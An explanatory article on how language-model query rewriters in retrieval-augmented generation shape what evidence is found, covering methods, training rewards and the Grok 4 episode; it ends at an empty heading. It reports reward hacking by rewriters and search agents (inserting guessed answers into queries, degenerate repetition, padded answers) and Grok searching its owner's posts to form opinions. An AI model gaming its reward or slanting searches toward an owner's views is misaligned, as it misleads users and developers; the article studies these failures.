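# How Query Rewriting Models Influence What Retrieval Systems Find

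## What is query rewriting, and how can it change the evidence a system finds?

In query rewriting, a search system replaces or supplements a user's question with text better suited to searching. Search engineers have done this for decades, for instance by adding synonyms from a dictionary or frequent words from the first documents retrieved. Today a language model often does the rewriting, commonly as part of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model is given documents from a search before it answers a question. Developers use RAG because a model's knowledge stops when its training stops. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a model cannot answer from a client's files or yesterday's news if it never trained on them.

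### From question to answer

The rewriter, which may be a separate model or a prompted call to the main one, turns a user's question into one or more search queries. The retriever scores the documents in a collection against each rewritten query and returns the highest-scoring ones. The generator, a language model, writes the answer from those documents.

Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) called this sequence "rewrite-retrieve-read" in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. In their notation, the rewriter turns the input x into a query x̃, the retriever fetches documents for x̃, and the generator reads those documents together with the original x. The generator therefore answers the user's question using documents selected for a query the user did not write. No step in the basic sequence compares x with x̃. A change of meaning between the two is called query drift.

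Working systems have more parts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists seven steps, including re-ranking, in which a slower and more accurate model reorders the documents the retriever returned. Because re-ranking only reorders these documents, it cannot add one that the search missed.

The two main kinds of retriever, sparse and dense, both work only from the text they receive. A sparse retriever such as BM25, the standard baseline, looks for exact word matches, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and compares those, so it can match two texts that share no words.

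### Why systems rewrite

Tang and colleagues describe users' queries as "short, ambiguous, and often not phrased like the evidence that answers them". Someone who types "jaguar speed" may mean the animal or the car. A patient writes "heart attack", but the cardiology article uses "myocardial infarction". Huang and Huang (2024) call this problem vocabulary mismatch in *The Survey of Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation in Large Language Models*.

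Conversation makes things worse, because people lean on what they have already said. Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting*, collected about 80,000 questions from 14,000 conversations and had annotators rewrite each question so that it made sense alone. Only 9% needed no change. In 52% the annotators had to replace words, most often pronouns, and in 38% they had to insert something the speaker had left out. (The researchers had asked for follow-ups with missing words, so ordinary chat may have a different mix.)

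Rewriting such questions improves retrieval substantially. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MTRAG-UN*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. For questions that depended on earlier turns, their best retriever placed 39% of the relevant passages in its top five results when it searched with the user's last message, and 52% when it searched with a rewritten version. For questions that already stood alone, the figure rose from 40% to 46%, so a rewriter changes what the system finds even when no context is missing. These gains give designers good reason to keep the rewriting step.

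### The forms of rewriting

The mildest form of query rewriting is paraphrase, which might turn "Can I have coffee while pregnant?" into "caffeine intake during pregnancy". Expansion keeps the original query and adds related terms, such as "myocardial infarction" and "stent" for "heart attack treatment".

Decomposition splits a question that no single document is likely to answer. For example, "How old was Einstein when he won the Nobel Prize?" becomes one search for his date of birth and another for the date of the prize. Conversational rewriting adds missing context from earlier turns. In an example from Anantha and colleagues, a user who has been asking about yoga then asks, "Does it help in reducing stress?", and the rewrite replaces "it" with "Yoga".

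A stranger method is to have the model invent an answer and search with that. The invented passage is called a pseudo-document, and the reasoning behind it is that a document looks more like an answer than like a question. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced the best-known version, HyDE. A language model receives the question with an instruction to write a paragraph answering it. An encoder f turns that paragraph into a vector, and the retriever returns the real documents whose vectors lie closest. To steady the result, the method can sample N paragraphs d₁ to d_N and average them, with the question q itself included in one variant:

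v = (f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)) / (N + 1)

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated paragraph may contain false details, but they expect the encoder, which compresses a passage into one vector, to lose most of them. By averaging, they also assume that the question has one meaning, and they leave ambiguous questions to later work. This assumption matters for disputed topics. If the paragraphs a model invents about a product are mostly reassuring, the averaged vector would probably be closer to the reassuring documents.

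*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) appends the pseudo-document to the question instead of searching with it alone. For BM25, it also repeats the question five times so that a long generated passage does not outweigh a short question. For the question "who sings monk theme song", the model wrote a passage that correctly named Randy Newman but dated the song's use in the series to 2002 instead of 2003. The real passage that answers the question also names Newman, so a retriever that matches words scores it higher for the shared name. If the model had named another singer, the retriever would have given higher scores to documents about that singer.

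Their figures show how much keeping the user's own words improves retrieval. They tested on TREC Deep Learning 2019, a small set of web-search questions with human relevance grades, and measured nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BM25 scored 0.512 with the question alone, 0.487 with the pseudo-document alone and 0.662 with both.

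The last form is used by search agents, which are language models that write their own queries over several rounds and read the results in between. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from pipelines by who controls the process. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the steps beforehand, while in an agent, the model chooses during the run whether to search, what for and how often. Asked why a bridge closed, an agent might search for "Harbour Bridge closure", read that engineers had found cracks, and then search for "Harbour Bridge crack inspection report". Nobody could have predicted the second query from the question. Some methods fall between pipelines and agents. For example, ThinkQE, described in *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), revises the terms it adds to a query over several rounds, using what the retriever has returned.

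The effect of rewriting on the results depends on the retriever. Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, tested ten rewriting methods under identical settings. On the same 2019 questions, a method called MUGI, which writes five pseudo-documents per question, raised BM25's score from 0.506 to 0.695. The same rewrites lowered the score of SPLADE, a retriever that adds related terms by itself, from 0.731 to 0.686.

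Both results mean that the top ten documents changed. The score can also stay the same when the top ten change, because a system may replace one relevant document with another. The relevance grades in such tests also don't measure which side of a dispute a document supports.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented supplement, marrowleaf, and a collection of five invented documents. A simple retriever counts how many of the query's words occur in each document, ignoring small words such as "is", "for" and "on". It sends the two documents with the highest counts (in bold) to the generator. The user asks, "Is marrowleaf safe for daily use?"

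| Document | User's question: "Is marrowleaf safe for daily use?" | Rewrite about benefits: "marrowleaf benefits for sleep and stress" | Rewrite about side effects: "marrowleaf side effects on the liver" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Marrowleaf is safe for daily use at low doses; nobody has studied it beyond a year." | **4** | 1 | 1 |
| B. "Daily marrowleaf is not safe for people with liver disease." | **3** | 1 | **2** |
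| C. "Customers report marrowleaf benefits such as deeper sleep and less stress." | 1 | **4** | 1 |
| D. "A small trial found marrowleaf benefits for sleep." | 1 | **3** | 1 |
| E. "Marrowleaf side effects include nausea and, in three patients, liver injury." | 1 | 1 | **4** |

The generator gives three different answers without making a mistake, because each query retrieves a different set of sources. With the user's own words, it receives A and B. A careful answer would be that low doses look safe for most people, long-term data are missing, and anyone with liver disease should not take it. With the benefits rewrite, the generator receives C and D, and can only report that people sleep better and that it found no mention of harm in its sources. With the side-effects rewrite, it receives E and B and writes a warning.

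The side-effects rewrite is the more instructive one because it seems helpful but loses document A, the only document that gives the general answer to the question. A person who asks whether something is safe probably wants to know about side effects, and a librarian might search that way.

Query2Doc's method of repeating the question changes the ranking here. If the question's words are counted five times and the benefits rewrite's words once, A scores 21, B 16 and C 9. With the side-effects rewrite, A scores 21, B 17 and E 9. A and B return to the top in both cases, which protects the user's meaning but also means that the rewrite no longer affects which two results rank highest.

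Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran an experiment close to this in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They asked people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and to type a search for it. Their custom search engine ignored what people typed and fetched Google's top ten results for the item's name plus either "health benefits" or "health risks". Among 674 participants, those given the benefits results then rated the item healthier than those given the risks results (4.30 against 3.62 on average). The paper reports an effect size of d = 1.97, but its test statistic and sample size imply about 0.35, so the shift was real but fairly modest.

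In a check on a related study about caffeine, the researchers told people they were seeing results for different search terms but showed them all the same page. Their beliefs did not differ, which suggests that differences in belief come from the documents. However, the participants were people reading search results, and the query substitution followed a fixed template that was blunter than most of what a language model would write. The experiment shows that swapping the query can change a reader's beliefs, but not how often deployed rewriters make such swaps.

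### In what sense the influence is hidden

Someone using a RAG system sees their question, the answer, and perhaps some citations, but often not the rewritten query. Citations are of limited help because they link statements in the answer only to documents that the retriever returned. A reader who checks every citation in the benefits answer above will find that documents C and D support it, but won't see document B, which a reader with liver disease needed.

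Tang and colleagues make the same point from an engineer's perspective. When a rewrite goes wrong, the system still returns an answer, but it is weaker, and nothing in the answer shows where the loss happened. To find out, somebody has to run the search the system did not run and compare the results.

People may not notice that a set of documents is one-sided even when they can see the documents, because each one is about the topic. Leung and Urminsky's participants saw the search results and rated the two sets about equally useful and relevant.

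The substitution can be hidden from users without being secret or deliberate. The system has to produce the rewritten query as text anyway, and van Duijn and colleagues advise developers to log it along with the documents it returned. Developers who do this can see the substitution, but users usually have no access to the log.

### Where influence can enter

A rewritten query depends on more than the question, and each thing it depends on is a way in:

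- Training. A developer who trains a rewriter chooses what to reward. Ma and colleagues rewarded queries largely by how well the generator's final answer matched a reference answer; a different reward would produce different queries.
- Operator instructions. The company that runs the system usually writes the rewriter's prompt. Gao and colleagues gave HyDE a different instruction for each dataset, and in a deployed product one altered line would reach every user's searches.
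- The user's own wording. When Leung and Urminsky had 713 people write a search about a food or drink of their choice, those who already thought it healthy tended to write searches that leaned towards benefits (a correlation of 0.34). A rewriter starts from wording like that.
- Conversation and memory. The rewriter that correctly replaces "it" with "Yoga" takes the word from earlier turns, and it can take a mistaken assumption from the same place. Where a system stores notes about its users, those can enter queries too.
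- Documents already read. Search agents write later queries after reading earlier results, and two of the methods that Bigdeli and colleagues tested, LameR and CSQE, feed the first ten documents back to the model before it rewrites. Text that an attacker has planted in the collection can therefore affect the next search as well as the answer.

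## What are rewriting models trained to do?

Many rewriters were never trained specifically to rewrite queries. A developer prompts a general-purpose language model for search queries, perhaps with an example or two, and sends the output to the retriever. Ma and colleagues, for instance, told ChatGPT to think step by step and "provide search engine queries for knowledge that you need". Such a model has learned a lot about how people write and search, but it gets no feedback on what its queries find.

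A trained rewriter, usually a smaller, cheaper model, does get feedback. In reinforcement learning, developers run the model's queries through the search system, score the outcome with a formula (the reward), and adjust the model so that high-scoring queries become more likely. The model ends up writing queries that score well, including ones its developers would not have chosen.

### Rewrite-Retrieve-Read

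The 2023 system of Ma and colleagues is still worth studying, though its models are now old. They trained their rewriter, a 770-million-parameter language model called T5-large, in two stages.

In the first stage, a warm-up, T5 learned to imitate ChatGPT's rewrites. ChatGPT rewrote the training questions, Bing searched with the rewrites, and ChatGPT tried to answer from the results. The researchers trained T5 only on the rewrites that led to a correct answer. This filter checked only the answer, so it kept a rewrite that dropped half the question if the answer was still correct, and discarded a faithful one if ChatGPT misread the page. ChatGPT could also answer 42% of the questions in one of the test sets without any documents, so some rewrites probably passed the filter without helping.

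In the second stage, T5 wrote its own queries and received a reward for each:

R = EM + λ_f·F1 + λ_h·Hit − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

- EM (exact match) is 1 if the generator's answer is identical to the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- F1 gives partial credit, from 0 to 1, for words that the two answers share.
- Hit is +1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, and −1 if it does not.
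- KL measures how far the rewriter's word probabilities (π_θ) have moved from those it had after the warm-up (π₀). Subtracting it discourages strange text.
- λ_f, λ_h and β are weights that the developers choose.

The KL term keeps the rewriter close to its starting model, but not necessarily to the user's question. No part of the formula compares the rewritten query with the question, or measures how many sources the search found or whether they agree.

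The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on three sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, AmbigNQ questions are clarified versions of real web searches, and PopQA questions are about obscure things.

| | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.4 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Search with the user's question | 30.5 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| Search with ChatGPT's rewrite | 32.8 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
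| Search with the trained rewriter's query | 34.4 | 47.8 | 45.7 |

The trained rewriter beat searching with the original question by two to four points. On HotpotQA, searching with the original question was worse than not searching, presumably because a long compound question retrieves irrelevant text. On AmbigNQ, rewriting raised the share of questions whose retrieved text contained the answer from 76% to 82%, but correct answers rose by only two points.

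On PopQA, the small rewriter performed slightly worse than ChatGPT. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, where it is sometimes best not to search. The rewriter could skip the search by outputting "None". A rewriter with that option determines whether the generator gets any evidence, as well as which evidence it gets.

### Rewarding the documents

Rewards based on answers need a reference answer for every training question, and running the generator each time is slow. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *RaFe*, used a reranker's scores instead. If a rewrite q′ of question q retrieves a set of documents D′, the reward is their average score:

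S(q, q′) = (1/|D′|) · Σ M(q, d′), summed over each document d′ in D′

The reranker M scores each document against q, the user's original question. If a rewrite drifts off the subject, its documents should score badly, so this reward indirectly checks fidelity. In one of the paper's examples, a rewriter trained only by imitation changed a question asking for an athlete into one asking for a competition, while the version trained with the reranker kept the focus on the athlete. The reward doesn't check balance, because the formula scores documents one at a time, so five pages from one manufacturer can score as high as five independent ones.

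The reranker is also faster. It scored 30,000 training examples in 40 minutes, compared with 78 hours for a language model answering the questions.

Mao and colleagues tested two ways of using a rewrite. When it replaced the user's question, the best-performing variant of their training barely changed the share of correct answers, by between −0.1 and +1.3 points across six tests. An ordinary prompted rewrite did worse than the original question on all six. When the system instead kept the results for the user's question, added those for two rewrites and reranked them all, the share of correct answers rose by 1.4 to 4.3 points. So most of the benefit came from searching with the rewrites as well as the question. Keeping the original search also limits the damage from a bad rewrite.

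*DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dropped the reranker as well and used the retrieval score itself as the reward, plus a term for correct formatting. For questions with a known answer, a query earned 5 points if a passage containing the answer ranked in the top five, 4 points for the top 20, and so on down to 0.1 for the top 3,000. A query that did worse than that lost 3.5 points. For medical literature, the reward depended on recall, the share of known relevant studies that the search found.

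On PubMed, the main index of medical papers, a three-billion-parameter rewriter raised recall from 10% to 65%, while the best earlier system had reached 25%. This is a very large gain, though the starting point was low partly because the original queries were structured descriptions of patients and treatments, which people would not normally enter into PubMed.

Such a rewriter can also learn to add restrictions that the user didn't ask for. In one example, the question was whether the drug desmopressin reduces blood transfusions around surgery. The trained rewriter produced a query that required the phrase "Randomized Controlled Trial", which was not in the question. This is probably because the studies counted as relevant in training were those cited by published systematic reviews, which cite many trials. A doctor might well approve of the restriction, but someone looking for rare side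 effects, which often appear first in case reports, would miss the papers they needed and might not know it.

### Search agents trained on the final answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a whole search agent at once, with the shortest reward of all:

r = EM(predicted answer, reference answer)

Each search returns three passages. The agent receives a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues left search advice out of the prompt, so the agent's search habits came from this reward and its earlier training. They also excluded the retrieved passages from the training calculation, to improve the agent's own text rather than teach it to reproduce web pages. Including the passages lowered the average score from 0.431 to 0.343.

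The larger of the two models answered an average of 43% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 30% for ordinary RAG with the same retriever. The smaller model answered 33% correctly, compared with 27% for ordinary RAG. The larger model also learned to search more often as training went on.

This reward does not score the queries themselves. A one-sided query is rewarded along with the rest of the run if the final answer is right, and a careful one is penalized if the agent makes a mistake in its last sentence.

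The approach spread quickly. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several other agents, including DeepResearcher and WebSailor, whose developers used reinforcement learning to teach them when to search, what to search for and how deeply to read. More recently, *QREF* (2026) went back to scoring queries. An agent drafts a batch of queries, and a second model refines them using the original question and the agent's reasoning so far. During training, the system runs both batches and checks which expected entities, such as names, appear in the results. The reward depends on which of these entities the refined batch gains or loses compared with the draft, with a heavy penalty for rewrites that return empty or malformed results.

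Counting entities gives much more information about the quality of a query than a single score for the final answer. But it would not distinguish a page that praises a product from one that warns against it, because both name the product.

### Equal rewards, different sources

Suppose a user asks about the invented supplement from the earlier example: "When did regulators approve marrowleaf?" The reference answer is 2011. The retriever again counts matching words, but this time it returns only the document with the most matches.

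| | Rewrite 1: "marrowleaf approved successful trial" | Rewrite 2: "marrowleaf approved liver injuries" |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieved | "Regulators approved marrowleaf in 2011 after a successful trial." | "Regulators approved marrowleaf in 2011 despite liver injuries in two patients." |
| Generator's answer | 2011 | 2011 |
| Reward used by Ma and colleagues, before the KL term | 1 + λ_f + λ_h | 1 + λ_f + λ_h |
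| Reward used by Jiang and colleagues, before the format term | 5 | 5 |
| Reward used by Jin and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

A reranker would probably score the two documents about equally as well, since both answer the question in nearly the same words.

Someone who only wanted the year loses nothing here. But training would not penalize a rewriter for routinely adding "successful trial", and the rewriter could then do the same with "Is marrowleaf safe?". The training questions would do little to correct this, because the usual collections consist mostly of questions with one short, settled answer. The rewards allow such habits, but that doesn't show that training produces them.

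There is evidence, though, that different query styles can earn similar rewards. Jiang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model using the same PubMed search. The models reached similar recall, but the Qwen model's queries were much longer.

### When rewriters exploit the reward

Reward hacking is when a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. The best-documented possible example in query rewriting is a model putting the answer into the query.

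Jiang and colleagues used another language model to flag every query that contained the answer when it couldn't be derived from the question. They then deleted those answers and searched again. In the main text, they report that their trained rewriter inserted such answers in 22% of queries on Natural Questions, 42% on TriviaQA and 5% on SQuAD, three standard question sets, while an appendix gives 33%, 57% and 11%. The inserted answers accounted for most of the improvement over the original question on TriviaQA, but retrieval on Natural Questions stayed fairly strong without them.

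The paper's main text presents this as a strategy that the model sensibly adapts to each dataset, while the appendix warns that it is "potentially artificially inflating retrieval performance". Both can be true, depending on whether the model's guess is right. If it is, the query finds a passage that supports it, which is useful to a reader who wants a source. Otherwise, the system searches for support for a wrong answer. A wrong guess tends to earn less reward in training, but once the system is in use there is no reference answer to check against. Training isn't the only cause, since prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote answers into their queries.

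The same team saw a cruder failure when it trained a model to write queries without reasoning first. Long queries earned rewards early on, so the queries kept growing, and after 600 training steps the model was repeating phrases such as "ovarian atrophy". It still reached 52% recall on PubMed, five times the figure for the original queries, which shows that a query can score well on retrieval without making sense to a person.

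Trained queries can also look better than they are. Given the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed" to check, the rewriter produced a query that looks balanced because it covers both "employed" and "unemployed". But the query also contained his name four times. The original claim had mostly brought up pages about unemployment, while the rewritten query brought up the article about him first. The repeated name is the more likely reason, because the retriever matches words.

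*SAGE* (2025) reports "pervasive reward hacking" of nearly the opposite kind. Modern retrievers do well with the user's own words, so the rewriter learned to earn the reward by copying the question. The developers added a fixed penalty for any query identical to the question.

Whether copying counts as hacking is debatable, because when the user's wording already works, leaving it unchanged is the most faithful rewrite. For "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?", Jiang and colleagues' rewriter returned the question unchanged and scored 0.88 out of 1, while GPT-4o's rewrite scored 0. The penalty for copying in *SAGE* would have discouraged returning the question unchanged, even though that was the better choice here.

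Search agents learn to exploit similar loopholes in how their answers are scored. *R1-Searcher* (2025) gave credit for any answer that contained the correct one, and its agent often wrote long answers full of extra material. *MaskSearch* (2025) used a comparable reward, and its agent also padded its answers. When *MaskSearch* added a penalty for length, the agent listed several candidate answers instead.

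### Rewriters trained on business results

Companies can also get feedback from their own search systems and customers. *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes BEQUE, a rewriter for the Chinese shopping site Taobao. According to Mao and colleagues, its training feedback came from scoring functions built into Taobao's search system. These functions judged rewrites by the site's own measures, without using a reference answer.

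The model was too slow to run while a shopper waited, so Taobao generated rewrites in advance and stored them in a lookup table. It did this for less common queries, those for which fewer than 70% of the results were related products. When a shopper typed one of these queries, the system searched with both the original and the rewrite and passed the combined results to ranking. The stored rewrites covered 27% of page views in Taobao's main search, so many searches included words the shoppers had not typed.

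*CoRe* (2026) describes a rewriter for a large video-search service that learns from clicks. Its reward compares how well the rewritten query matches videos people clicked with how well it matches videos they ignored in the same session. In a pilot, the rewriter learned to add clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model used for matching gave slightly higher scores to videos that shared words with the query, and clicked videos tended to cover more topics than ignored ones. The extra words therefore raised the score for clicked videos and left the score for ignored videos almost unchanged.

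A second flaw hid part of the problem. The system cut every query to a maximum length before scoring it, so text beyond the limit did not lower the reward. The reward figures therefore looked normal while more and more rewrites reached the limit.

Click-based rewards have a more basic weakness for factual questions, because people don't always click on the most accurate result. This may hardly matter for a shop or a video site, but it would be a bigger concern for a health service that trained its rewriter this way.

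### Where rewriting helps and where it hurts

The most careful comparison of prompted rewriters is the April 2026 study by Bigdeli and colleagues. They tested ten methods with four language models (a large and a small one from each of two families), three retrievers and nine collections, ranging from web search to finance, biomedicine and news. They tuned nothing to suit a particular retriever, so differences in the scores should mostly reflect the methods.

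The table gives average nDCG@10 over eight of the nine collections, with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter. BM25 matches words, SPLADE adds related terms by itself, and BGE compares vectors.

| Query sent to the retriever | BM25 | SPLADE | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.599 |
| With added keywords (Query2Keyword) | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.580 |
| With five pseudo-documents (MUGI) | 0.546 | 0.528 | 0.624 |
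| With text based partly on the first results (CSQE) | 0.535 | 0.540 | 0.616 |

Rewriting helps BM25 a lot. On the 2019 web-search questions, BM25 with the best rewrites scored within 0.01 of BGE with the original question, which makes it an attractive option for anyone who would rather not build and run a vector index. Rewriting helps BGE less, and adding keywords makes its results worse. With SPLADE, none of the ten methods scored higher on average than the user's original question, but they usually helped it find more of the relevant documents in a longer list of results, which is useful if a reranker follows.

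These averages leave out the ninth collection, a set of deliberately hard web questions called DL-HARD, because one of its figures looks wrong. With the unrewritten questions, BGE found only 23% of the relevant documents in its first thousand results, compared with about 85% on the two sister collections. BM25 found 68% on DL-HARD. Bigdeli and colleagues treat BGE's jump after rewriting as a striking success, but a faulty baseline run seems a more likely explanation.

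Bigger rewriters were not reliably better. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, did nearly as well as GPT-4.1, although Qwen2.5-7B made results worse on the biomedical collection. The ranking of the rewriting methods also changed with the model, and the rankings under GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano had no statistically significant correlation. A claim that one method beats another may therefore hold only for the model it was tested with.

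Training a rewriter with a particular retriever seems to prevent much of the harm that rewriting can cause. On FEVER, a set of claims to check, a vector retriever scored 82.5 out of 100 with the original text, about 73 with GPT-4o's rewrites, and 84.1 with Jiang and colleagues' trained rewriter. Across all eight of their collections, the trained rewriter never lowered the vector retriever's score.

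However, a rewriter trained for one retriever may not suit any other. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) tested this on a collection of text and images. Searching with the user's question scored 73.8, and using a rewriter trained for the retriever being tested scored 82.1. Rewriters trained for a word-matching retriever and a vector retriever scored only 41.3 and 42.3. A company that replaces its retriever but keeps the old rewriter could therefore get much worse results than from searching with the user's own words.

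## Has a deployed system been shown to steer its own searches?

A deployed system steers its own searches when it writes queries that favour a source, a seller or a point of view the user did not ask for. This accusation has caused two public controversies. In July 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok 4 found it searching for the opinions of the company's owner, Elon Musk, and others reproduced the behaviour within a day. In October 2023, an article in *Wired* accused Google of replacing people's queries with more profitable ones, but the magazine withdrew the article the same week.

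### What Google and OpenAI say they do

Both companies say that their products search with words the user did not type. Google calls its method query fan-out and, in its current guide for website owners, defines it as a "set of concurrent, related queries generated by the model" to fetch more results for the user's question. In the guide's example, someone asks how to fix a weedy lawn, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to stop weeds growing.

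These queries are fairly balanced, since one is for weedkillers and another is for ways to avoid them. But Google picked the example to explain the feature, so it isn't evidence of how balanced real fan-outs are.

Google has described the method in similar terms since it launched AI Mode, its conversational search, in the US in May 2025. In *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*, Solis quotes the launch announcement's phrase "issuing a multitude of queries simultaneously on your behalf". According to an older Google help page, *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary results) may also use fan-out, and the links in both features are "wider and more diverse" than those of a classic search. The links may well come from more websites, but pages from different sites can still agree with one another.

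Fan-out also uses sources other than web pages. In an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*, Google vice-president Robby Stein said it draws on live data from Google Finance and the Shopping Graph, Google's product database.

When ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it "typically rewrites your query into one or more targeted queries", according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. In the company's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025".

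The opening query drops the word "cancer" and adds "immunotherapy" and a year. The follow-up names one experimental drug that the researcher never mentioned. A good research assistant might do the same, but ChatGPT's choice of which drug to look into further may lead its answer to cover that drug better than competing drugs.

ChatGPT can also add facts about the user to its searches. If someone asks for good restaurants nearby and their IP address places them in San Francisco, ChatGPT may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". If they have turned on memory, which stores facts from earlier chats, and have said they are vegan, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

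OpenAI introduced this use of memory in April 2025 with little publicity. Search Engine Land found it in a changelog and reported it in *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search*, quoting the help page of the time, which said memories would make queries "better and more useful". The current page no longer says this, only that ChatGPT may use "relevant saved memories".

Vegans presumably want vegan restaurants, so that example is easy to accept. It is less obvious which memories would be relevant to a question about a vaccine or an election.

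These descriptions show that widely used products routinely rewrite queries. Somebody has to read real queries to find out whether they are biased in some direction, and people were able to do that with Grok 4.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

Grok 4, which Musk presented as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, displayed its reasoning and searches as it worked. On 10 July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard showed how it handled a question about Israel and Palestine. 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*.

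The programmer Simon Willison paid $22.50 for a month's access and got the same behaviour on his first attempt. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, recounts, he asked "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and told Grok to answer in one word. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions and that searching might help. It searched for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and then searched the social network X for this:

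from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)

The two searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

The term "from:elonmusk" is a filter, so X could return only Musk's own posts, however relevant other people's posts were. The slanted query in the marrowleaf example changed which documents scored highest but did not exclude any.

Journalists found the same behavior on other subjects. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* describes tests by the news site TechCrunch, in which Grok looked up Musk's views on immigration and abortion. Its answer on immigration included a section on its "alignment with xAI Founder's views". When TechCrunch asked about innocuous topics, Grok did not consult Musk's posts.

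*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, an AFP report carried by eNCA, describes a case in which Musk influenced Grok's answer even though its search had found nothing by him on the subject. Asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok studied the polls and then turned to Musk's posts, the latest of which did not mention the election. It still warned that a proposal by the candidate Zohran Mamdani for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". Fixing the query alone might therefore not have removed the slant.

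AFP, however, found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases. Willison also reproduces a run in which another user asked his exact question. Grok wrote that its guidelines suggested looking for diverse sources, but then searched X for its own posts. When it found nothing recent, it searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and answered "Palestine".

The two opposite answers suggest that what Grok looked up affected what it said. However, language models can give different answers to the same question anyway, and neither user repeated the run with search turned off. It is also unclear how often Grok looked up Musk's views. Howard's figure of 54 out of 64 covers the citations in only one answer, and people are more likely to post striking runs.

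### Why Grok looked up its owner

Willison found no instruction from xAI that would explain this behavior. He asked Grok for its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and found no mention of Musk there or in the instructions for its search tool. For controversial questions, the prompt's instruction was to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders".

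A model can misreport its own instructions, but Willison saw no sign that xAI was hiding Grok's. The prompt included an instruction not to mention the guidelines unless a user explicitly asked, which implies that a user who asked could see them. When AFP asked Grok whether it had been instructed to consult Musk, it said it had not. That answer is weak evidence because it is a chatbot's account of itself, but it matched the prompt.

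Willison's best guess was that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when someone asks for its opinion it often checks what Musk thinks. Following another user's discovery, he changed only "who do you" to "who should one" in his question. Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then produced a table of arguments for each side instead of the one-word answer he had requested. Its sources ranged from the UN and the BBC to *Socialist Worker*.

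Willison's comparison is more informative than the tests on harmless topics because he changed only the wording of the question and kept the subject the same. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives "What's the best type of mango?" as a question that did not lead Grok to Musk, and infers that political subjects set off the search. But the mango question also didn't ask what Grok itself preferred, so either the subject or the wording could explain the result. Willison reports only one run of the reworded question, so his result is still only a strong hint.

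xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked "What do you think?", the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. But because it knew that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". A similar habit had caused another embarrassment. Asked for its surname, Grok had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

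The search for Musk's views was, in a way, an attempt to answer the question. "Who do you support?" is about the views of whoever is answering, and looking up what they have said before is a reasonable way to find out. Grok went wrong by looking up its owner's statements as if they were its own. Most of the reported cases seem to involve questions about Grok's own stance, and nobody has shown that it looked up Musk's views for factual questions, such as the population of Gaza.

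xAI responded in two steps. According to The Decoder's updates, by 13 July the company had added a comment to the system prompt saying that this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". That suggests xAI thought the cause lay in the trained model as well as the prompt. Two days later it added a line beginning "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". The line went on to rule out relying on the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI.

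The new line limits what Grok may base an answer on but does not forbid any search. The prompt already included an instruction that searches should represent all parties, and Grok still filtered for a single account. A more specific instruction may well work better, but neither Willison nor The Decoder reports repeating the test after the change.

### The accusation against Google

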